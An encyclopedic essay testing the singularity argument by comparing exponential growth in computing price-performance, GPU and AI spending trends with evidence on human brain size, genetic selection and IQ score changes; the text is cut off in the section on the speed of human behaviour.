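# Exponential versus linear growth in computing and in human biological capability

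## Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth, and the argument built on them

For more than a century, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has multiplied by a roughly constant factor every few years. Over the same period, the human brain and body have changed little. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others concluded from this contrast that machines will overtake people in ability, and that we can estimate when from the trend in computing. Several of them also claim that technological change as a whole is speeding up and will at some point outrun human understanding, a point they call the singularity.

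Both claims are about the shape of a curve over time. In ordinary speech, "exponential" often just means "fast", which hides distinctions the argument depends on.

### Types of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each period: x(t) = x₀ + ct, where x₀ is the starting value and c is the amount added. It grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. With a growth rate r, the formula is x(t) = x₀e^(rt), and the quantity doubles every (ln 2)/r periods, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. This doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes.

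Exponential growth can be slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the CITP Blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Computer capacity that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60% a year, and Felten thinks computing is remarkable for that rate rather than for growing exponentially.

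Growth that consumes resources cannot stay exponential forever. The logistic curve, or S-curve, is the simplest description of growth towards a ceiling K: dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The yearly gain is largest when x reaches half of K. After that, the gains shrink as x approaches K, which it never passes.

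Two other curves eventually outpace any exponential. In double exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the quantity is finite at every date. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, attributes this kind of growth to computing. He put the doubling time of computer speed per dollar at three years early in the twentieth century and one year by its end. Hyperbolic growth follows x(t) = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that several authors fitted this formula to world population, which stopped following it around 1970. He treats the infinity as a sign that the model stops applying near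 T, and finds few if any people who expect infinite progress.

Every curve in the table starts at 1. The logistic curve initially grows at the same rate as the exponential but has a ceiling of 1,000. The double exponential also starts at one doubling per period, but that rate doubles every ten periods. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at period 21.

| Growth | Formula | After 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 | Doubling time |
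|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 6 | 11 | 21 | lengthens |
| Exponential | 2^t | 32 | 1,024 | about 1,050,000 | constant |
| Logistic | 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^(−t)) | 31 | 506 | 999 | nearly constant, then lengthens |
| Double exponential | e^(10(2^(t/10) − 1)) | 63 | about 22,000 | about 11 trillion | shrinks, never to zero |
| Hyperbolic | 21/(21 − t) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 21 | shrinks to zero at period 21 |

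After five periods, the exponential and logistic curves differ by one part in 32, which is less than the error in most historical data. By period 20, they differ by a factor of about a thousand. The hyperbolic curve stays below even the linear one until period 20, when the two meet, and at period 21 it has no finite value.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, while linear growth appears as a curve that gradually flattens. A logistic curve rises in a straight line and then levels off. Double exponential and hyperbolic curves bend upwards. Kurzweil spoke of double exponential growth because his plot of 49 calculating machines bent upwards in this way.

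On an ordinary axis, an exponential seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot up. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve" and places the present close to it. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium, his online book, that the take-off of an exponential always appears to be about now. The values in the table support his objection. A graph of 2^t drawn to period 10 shows a bend near its right-hand edge. On a graph drawn to period 20, that bend disappears into the baseline, because 1,024 is about a thousandth of the new height.

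Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its consequences reach a turning point. When the early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million was also three doublings, but it had far larger effects. He added that one can extend a straight line into the future only if time is on a linear axis and the measured value is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that the underlying technologies will not saturate. He acknowledged that one of his best-known charts, which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer on two logarithmic axes, therefore cannot support a forecast. He claimed only that it shows the milestones came faster and faster.

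### Three meanings of "linear"

The contrast between exponential machines and linear humans runs together three statements, each of which needs its own evidence.

Kurzweil treats human biology as nearly flat, describing biological intelligence as "effectively of fixed capacity", which means constant rather than growing linearly. Even over evolutionary time, he sees very slow growth. In *The Six Epochs*, he estimates that brains in the most advanced line of mammals grew by roughly a cubic inch per 100,000 years, which is about a sixtieth of a cubic centimetre per century.

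Average height, life expectancy and intelligence test scores have each risen roughly linearly in some countries and periods. These gains may reflect better food, medicine and schooling more than any change in what genes and development allow, so they do not show that biological capacity is growing.

Kurzweil holds that people have an "intuitive linear view" of the future, in which the current pace of change continues, partly because a short stretch of an exponential looks straight. In a 2013 oral history for the Computer History Museum, he illustrated the difference by noting that thirty steps of one reach 30, while thirty doublings reach about a billion. His favourite example is the human genome. By his account, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the whole to take a century or more. At a constant pace it would take 10,000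 years, but if the yearly output doubled every year, the work would finish in the fourteenth year.

Kurzweil's evidence for this habit of mind is mostly such anecdotes, and people can also make the opposite error. He himself cites the stock-market bubble of the late 1990s, when investors priced in more than even exponential growth could deliver. Even if people often misjudge exponential growth, that is not evidence that a particular trend is exponential or will remain so.

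### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" came into this discussion through an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it contains nothing about intelligent machines or exponential curves. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had normal progress in mind. Two papers from 1965 supplied the ideas of exponential growth and intelligent machines. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He expected this to last at least ten years and to bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the future pace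 to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's page on Moore's law. He made no claim about minds. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good's reasoning did not depend on a hardware trend.

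Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, blamed the slow progress of artificial intelligence on computers that were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, and argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years. That date depended on more than the hardware trend. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he was counting on a project the size of the Apollo programme to wire a million small processors together. No such project came, and his estimate of the brain's processing power rose from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. By the late 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by about 2030. Vinge extrapolated the same hardware trend and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*,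 also estimated the brain's processing power and when hardware would match it, then considered the software, and placed superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil added a general theory, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each technology helps to make the next and so keeps the growth going.

### The argument in four premises

In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) argued that machines would overtake human brains in total computation in the 2020s. He put the capacity of all human brains together at about 10^26 calculations per second, a figure he called fixed for practical purposes. Machines performed millions of times fewer, but their total was growing exponentially or faster. Closing a millionfold gap takes about twenty doublings, so at one doubling a year from 2002, machines would catch up in 2022.

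| Step | Claim | Sections with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Computing grows exponentially. | How fast computing has grown since 1900 |
| Premise 2 | Human biological capacity is roughly constant. | How much human biological capacity has changed; Humans with tools, institutions and biological enhancement |
| Premise 3 | Capability follows computing. | When computers match the processing power of a brain; How much capability extra computing buys; Whether AI capability can be said to grow exponentially |
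| Premise 4 | The trend continues long enough. | Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns; Whether an exponential trend can be told from an S-curve; Whether progress speeds itself up or grows harder |
| Conclusion | Machines overtake people at a date that one can estimate. | What the comparison supports |

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that machines will overtake humans in calculations per second. Premise 3 is needed to reach a conclusion about what machines can do, and its defenders hold stronger and weaker versions of it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, maintains that AI machines' performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware. Kurzweil says that powerful enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and expects the software to come largely from studying how the brain works.

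Premise 4 depends on the size of the gap between machines and humans. If the human level is H, the machine level is M, and machines double every D years, they reach the human level in D × log₂(H/M) years. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a large error in H changes the date relatively little. If the brain is ten times as powerful as estimated, machines need 3.3 more doublings. An error in D changes the wait proportionally, so doubling D doubles the wait. Very large errors in H still matter. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where one minority believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion. With a doubling every 18 months, the first gap would take 15 years to close and the second about 50. Vinge added that if the larger figure were right, hardware progress might level off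 before machines reached the human level.

Overtaking a fixed level does not require exponential growth, although the language of singularity suggests that it does. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence gains a constant amount each year and eventually passes human intelligence, which stays fixed. He suggests that this may look sudden because people are poor at distinguishing degrees of ability far below their own. S-shaped growth also passes the human level if its ceiling is above that level. If the human level is 500 in the earlier table, the exponential curve passes it just before period 9 and the logistic curve just before period 10. If the human level is 2,000, the logistic curve never reaches it.

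A forecast of explosive change requires growth to continue long after computing overtakes human capability, and usually to accelerate. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would equal one human brain around 2023 and ten billion brains around 2049. That would require 33 further doublings in 26 years, or one about every nine months.

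## How fast computing has grown since 1900

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines with a person calculating by hand. In his index, someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. He gathered data on the speed and cost of 253 devices, from nineteenth-century mechanical calculators to 2006 desktop computers. The cost of a calculation included the machine's price, spread over its working life with interest, and its running costs.

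Nordhaus used different measures for different periods because no single task suits every machine on the list. Early calculators did little but add, so he compared them by addition time. In 1909 Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, described a test in which a column of figures took nine minutes to add by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. For mid-century computers, Nordhaus used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. For modern ones, he used benchmark programs, whose tasks include playing chess and compressing files.

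He then linked these measures into one series. An error at any link would distort everything after it, so he checked the result by having a desktop computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person in this direct test and 410 billion times as powerful according to the linked index. The figures before 1945 are much less reliable, since estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

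From 1850 to 2006, the speed of computing increased about 2 trillion-fold, and the number of calculations per inflation-adjusted dollar increased about 7 trillion-fold. Wages also grew, so an hour's pay bought 73 trillion times as many calculations in 2006 as in 1850. These increases average roughly 20% a year, but the rate varied widely. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates for each period into ordinary annual growth rates and doubling times.

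| Period | Annual growth in calculations per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The trend in the cost of computing changed around 1944, when engineers were moving from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Before then, the trend is too weak to distinguish from no change. The calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, but an expert could still beat a calculator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

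Rapid exponential growth in computing is about eighty years old, and a trend line drawn from 1900 includes four decades of slow progress. After 1945, the doubling time lengthened for forty years before it dropped below one year, which contradicts Kurzweil's claim that doubling times keep getting shorter. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

Nordhaus's rates are also much faster than those in official statistics. US government indexes show the price of computers falling by roughly 18 to 31% a year between 1969 and 2004, depending on the index and the years, while Nordhaus estimates that the price of computer power fell by more than 50% a year (all logarithmic rates). One reason is that the government inferred a computer's quality from its components instead of measuring its performance. Another is that buyers pay for much besides calculation, so the price of a calculation can fall much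 faster than the price of a computer. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 desktop computer accounted for $218, and the rest paid for the disk, the case, the software and other parts whose prices were falling more slowly.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, in 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of 2000, a doubling about every two years. The speed and price of computing have not always improved at the same rate as transistor counts. Calculations per dollar were doubling every year and a half in the 1950s, before integrated circuits were on the market. Nordhaus estimates that computer power grew 18% a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would indicate, even though he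 took the law to mean a doubling every 18 months.

Part of the extra speed came from faster clocks, which time the steps a processor works in. For about thirty years, each new generation of smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second.

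If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length, it takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its former value. If the engineers lower the voltage by the same factor, the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, and its power use becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or roughly half, of what it was. The chip then has twice as many transistors and runs about 40% faster, but produces about the same heat as before.

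This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, so it leaks more current when it is off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and faster clock multiply the power per transistor by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, which leaves it about the same. Since twice as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, the heat from that area doubles.

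Manufacturers responded by holding the clock speed down. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine ran at 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s, 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in the early 2000s. Twenty years later, processors still run at a few billion. But transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to do more calculations in each cycle.

### Parallel chips and lower precision

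Graphics processing units (GPUs) took this approach furthest. Manufacturers first built them to draw images, which takes many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Training an AI model also consists largely of such calculations, mostly multiplications of large grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 data-centre chips that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI hardware, released between 2007 and 2025.

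A basic core in these chips can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. NVIDIA increased the number of cores over the years, and in 2017 it added specialised units called Tensor Cores. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later versions handle larger grids.

NVIDIA also increased computing speed by using shorter numbers. A 16-bit number has fewer significant digits than a 32-bit one, but it takes half the memory and needs smaller circuits, and AI models usually still work well with the lower precision. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations per second. NVIDIA introduced hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and had hardware for 4-bit arithmetic by 2024. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit.

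Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling about every 13 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this claim, known as "Huang's law", compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, and that its rate of progress is nearly twice what they find.

In one dataset, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and that of 32-bit arithmetic every 1.67 years. The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, doubled every two to four years, depending on the type of chip. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chips has fallen since 2022 because the company now uses that chip space for AI.

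The chips also used more power and became more expensive. NVIDIA's top model used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Under Dennard scaling, chips had become faster without a matching rise in power. The launch price of NVIDIA's top model rose by about 23% a year. Across all 102 chips, 16-bit speed rose 62% a year, but 16-bit speed per dollar rose only 41% a year.

Memory improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed. A chip needs enough memory capacity to hold the numbers it works on and enough bandwidth, the rate at which data moves, to keep its cores busy. Capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every 3.3 years. Per dollar, capacity grew 9% a year and bandwidth about 8%. The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widens every year, so more and more programs spend their time waiting for data. For these programs, the growth in peak FLOP/s overstates the growth in useful speed.

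### Current price-performance

In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much computing performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It divided the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by an estimated 49% a year (90% interval of 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years).

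Growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's new generation of chips. The exponential curve is fitted to twelve quarters that contain one such switch, so a slightly different start or end date could change the rate considerably. A longer comparison gives the fit some support, though it rests on just two chips. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, which is also a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

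An earlier study by Epoch AI found slower growth. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Previous estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

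| What a dollar buys | Chips | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic (Epoch AI) | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Arithmetic, adjusted for precision (Epoch AI) | AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
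| Memory capacity (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8 years |
| Memory bandwidth (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 9 years |

The estimates for arithmetic differ partly because they count different chips. The study of 470 GPUs gives every model equal weight regardless of sales, and many of the models are graphics cards for home computers. The 2026 estimate weights each chip by the money spent on it, so it reflects what AI companies bought.

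The studies also measure performance differently. The older one uses 32-bit arithmetic throughout. The 2026 estimate multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score. Specialised units like Tensor Cores do raise it. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that analyses understate progress when they separate these units from the rest of the chip, and that some earlier analyses underestimated the annual growth rate of 16-bit speed by 26 to 37 percentage points.

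Estimates also differ because they use different prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, which makes their growth per dollar somewhat slower than it would be in constant dollars. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. All of these studies rely on theoretical peak speeds. Our World in Data warns that the purchase prices in its chart *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which is based on Epoch's data, leave out electricity, cooling and buildings.

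These differences greatly affect forecasts. A millionfold gap, or twenty doublings, would take 34 years to close at 1.7 years per doubling and 49 years at 2.46. It would take more than 160 years if memory per dollar were the limit.

### Growth through spending

Price-performance is the amount of computing that one dollar buys. The total amount of computing also depends on how much people spend, and it has grown much faster than price-performance. Nordhaus estimated that the United States had a thousandth of a unit of computer power per hour of work in 1900, where one unit is a person calculating by hand. The figure was about one unit by the middle of the century and about a trillion by 2005.

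Spending also contributed to the growth in speed of the largest machines. Between 1993 and 2006, the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer grew by 87% a year, a higher rate than for the ordinary computers in Nordhaus's data. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest in 2006, had 131,072 processors. Such machines were poor value for money. A stock IBM supercomputer from 2002 cost about 34 times as much per FLOP/s as a desktop computer from 2004.

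According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold rise. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same period, so the computing capacity sold per quarter grew about fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and hardware price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed fivefold. The match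 is only approximate because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and developers have also trained models for longer, but higher spending again contributes far more than better hardware.

Spending on computing cannot keep rising at this pace for as long as price-performance might. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach well over $2 trillion a year by 2029.

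The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than leading developers' use of them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. For a time, a developer can outgrow the supply by taking a larger share of the chips. But Epoch AI notes that once the leading developers hold most of the world's AI chips, their computing can grow only as fast as total production. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could speed up only with dramatic changes to the economy.

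The choice among these rates matters for Premise 1. Kurzweil's predictions about what $1,000 will buy depend on price-performance, which currently doubles in about 20 months. A forecast of when the largest AI systems will reach some amount of computing also depends on total spending. Extending the five-month doubling of training compute for decades assumes that budgets will keep multiplying too.

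### The memory shortage of 2026

Computer memory has recently become much more expensive. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the main type of working memory in new computers, cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The amount of memory that a dollar buys fell by more than four fifths in those eleven months, reversing about two and a half doublings.

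The cause was demand, not worse engineering. In December 2025, the market research firm IDC traced the shortage to AI data centres in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*. By the third quarter of 2026, the memory industry's revenue from DRAM, the category that includes DDR5, was 369% higher than a year before, but the amount of memory it shipped had risen only about 4%. Contracts and fixed AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity, according to IDC's latest forecast, as reported by Gangwar in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

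Few analysts foresaw how far prices would rise. At IDC, Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025) expected the average smartphone to cost $465 in 2026. A year later, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), IDC estimated $586 for 2026, up 28.7% from 2025, and expected $682 in 2027. Average personal computer prices are also rising, by an expected 34.8% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2026. These averages exaggerate the increase for any particular device, because manufacturers are dropping their cheapest models. IDC expects them to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

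AI companies also pay the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Epoch's figure of 49% annual improvement in AI chips covers purchases up to the end of 2025, so it includes little of this rise, and the improvement in 2026 could be smaller.

A shortage can end when manufacturers build more factories. IDC expects this one to ease somewhat in the second half of 2028, but still expects personal computers to cost more then than they did in 2025. A price trend measured over decades can continue after an interruption of this length, as it did after the slow decade that followed 1975, but each year without progress still delays a forecast such as Kurzweil's $1,000 computer by a year.

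## How much human biological capacity has changed

Premise 2 is that human biological capacity stays roughly constant while computing grows. No single test measures that capacity, so the evidence comes from separate data on brains, genes, test scores, speed and bodies. The premise covers only unaided people, so it excludes tools, implants and embryo selection. Even with those excluded, several of the measures changed a good deal during the twentieth century, and some are now falling.

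### Brain size

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and its brain size shows no clear trend for most of that time. *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1,458 cubic centimetres for 136 skulls from before the end of the last ice age, 11,700 years ago. Most estimates for people today are between 1,300 and 1,400. The paper estimates the decline at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres and cites nearly ninety years of earlier studies that also found a decline. In a survey of 14,000 skulls, most of the decrease occurred within the last 3,000 years.

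In 2021 the same group had proposed that, because brains use a lot of energy, a smaller brain may have been enough once people lived in large societies where others could remember things for them. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, replied that the data could not show a recent decline. Of the 987 specimens, 578 came from the last century and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most for the hypothesis. Complex societies also arose at different times in different places, so a single worldwide date is a poor test of the idea. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls within each century, so that every century counted equally, the decline disappeared.

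DeSilva and colleagues answered that this averaging gives a century with one odd skull the same weight as a century with hundreds. They replaced a disputed collection, added skulls from the thinly covered period and still found the difference. De Caro (2024), who was not part of the dispute, then noted in a commentary on *Human brains have shrunk* that about 20 of the 25 skulls in a sample from Algeria were probably men's. Men's brains are larger on average, so the sample made brains from 11,500 years ago look too large. Without it, he still found a decline, but a gradual one that probably began when the species did. Time explained only about 5% of the variation among the skulls, because individual brains can differ by more than 1,000 cubic centimetres.

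The dispute hardly matters to Premise 2, because even the fastest proposed decline, 150 cubic centimetres in 3,000 years, is only 5 cubic centimetres per century, or less than half of one per cent of brain volume. Kurzweil's figure for the growth of mammal brains is far smaller still. Brain volume is also a poor guide to ability. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that brains shrank during the period when technology advanced most.

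Brain scans show a faster change in the other direction. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,226 people from families in a long-running health study in Massachusetts. After adjustment for age and sex, the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres for people born in the 1930s and 1,321 for those born in the 1970s, a rise of 7%. Increased height explains only a little of this rise. The scans left out the lowest part of the skull, so these volumes can't be compared with the fossil volumes. The gain from one decade of birth to the next also shrank, from 30 millilitres to 21, 19 and then 17.

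Evolution could not have produced this change in forty years. DeCarli and colleagues suspect the cause was better conditions in early life, which they think may help explain why dementia has become less common. It is less clear whether the change made anyone more capable. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, had 15% more surface area in the youngest group but was a fifth thinner, and its total volume showed no significant trend. Most participants came from white, middle-class families associated with one town, so other populations may differ.

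### Genetic selection

Ancient DNA gives a more direct view of evolution. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 living people. A genetic variant can become common because it helps its carriers or because a population that already had it moved in. To separate the two, the study predicted each variant's frequency from how closely people were related, then tested whether including the date at which they lived improved the prediction. A steady trend over time that ancestry doesn't explain points to selection. The study found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeds 99%.

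The same study examined polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up many variants, each weighted by its association with the trait in people today. Over roughly 10,000 years, the scores for measures of cognitive performance rose by about one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread in a population (15 points on an IQ scale). At about 30 years per generation, that is 0.003 standard deviations per generation.

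Even this small number should be interpreted cautiously, because the associations come from industrial societies, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear what the same variants did for a farmer or herder thousands of years ago. The most strongly selected variants affect blood, immunity and inflammation far more often than expected by chance, but the researchers detected no such excess for mental or behavioural traits.

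Polygenic scores for schooling also reflect more than biology. In *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits*, children whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. Adjusting for their parents' scores reduced the difference to 0.22, so about a third of the apparent effect reflected factors such as the homes parents provide or people's tendency to marry others like themselves.

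In at least one modern population, selection has acted against genetic variants associated with more education. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) examined about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children and had them later, even compared with people who had the same amount of schooling. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per generation. Because the score captures only some of the relevant variants, Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic component might be falling two to three times as fast.

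That rate is ten times the ancient one, and it cannot have lasted long, because over 10,000 years it would change the score by ten standard deviations. Over the eighty years of electronic computing, it would change the score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and anything the score predicts by even less.

### Intelligence test scores

Test scores have changed much faster than genes. Publishers of IQ tests set the average score on each new version to 100 by trying it out on a sample of the population. When people also take an older version, they usually score above 100 on it, so they outperform the earlier sample. The political scientist James Flynn documented this rise, now called the Flynn effect, in many countries in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from 31 countries between 1909 and 2013 and found an average gain of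 2.8 points per decade. Scores for abstract reasoning rose about twice as fast as scores for acquired knowledge.

The Flynn effect is the best candidate for linear growth in human mental ability, but the rise in scores is hard to interpret as an equal rise in ability. Extrapolated back to 1910, it implies that the average person then would score about 70 on a current IQ test, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe earlier generations were so limited. He thought schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical cases, skills that raise scores on these tests.

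Gains in IQ scores have slowed in several countries, and scores have fallen in some, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. One proposed genetic cause is that people with lower scores have more children, which would lower the average. Immigration could also lower the average without any change in the scores of families already there.

Nearly all young men in Norway took the same ability test before military service. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) uses the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. The average score rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell by roughly two to three points per decade.

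The two economists then compared brothers. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so on average an older brother has no genetic advantage over a younger one. If the decline came only from a changing mix of families, scores would fall across the population but not from older to younger brothers. The differences between brothers born in different years showed the same rise, turning point and fall as the population's scores, so the cause was something that changed within families over time.

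This rules out differences between families as the main cause in Norway, but it does not identify the environmental cause. Changes in schools, reading habits or screen use would all affect brothers born years apart, as would an outdated test with words and problems that younger men met less often. The study also covers only men in one country, but the sizes of the effects support an environmental explanation more generally. A gain of 2.8 points per decade is almost 0.2 standard deviations, nearly twenty times the genetic change in Iceland and in the opposite direction.

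### The speed of human behaviour

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂(N) bits, so twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among about a million.

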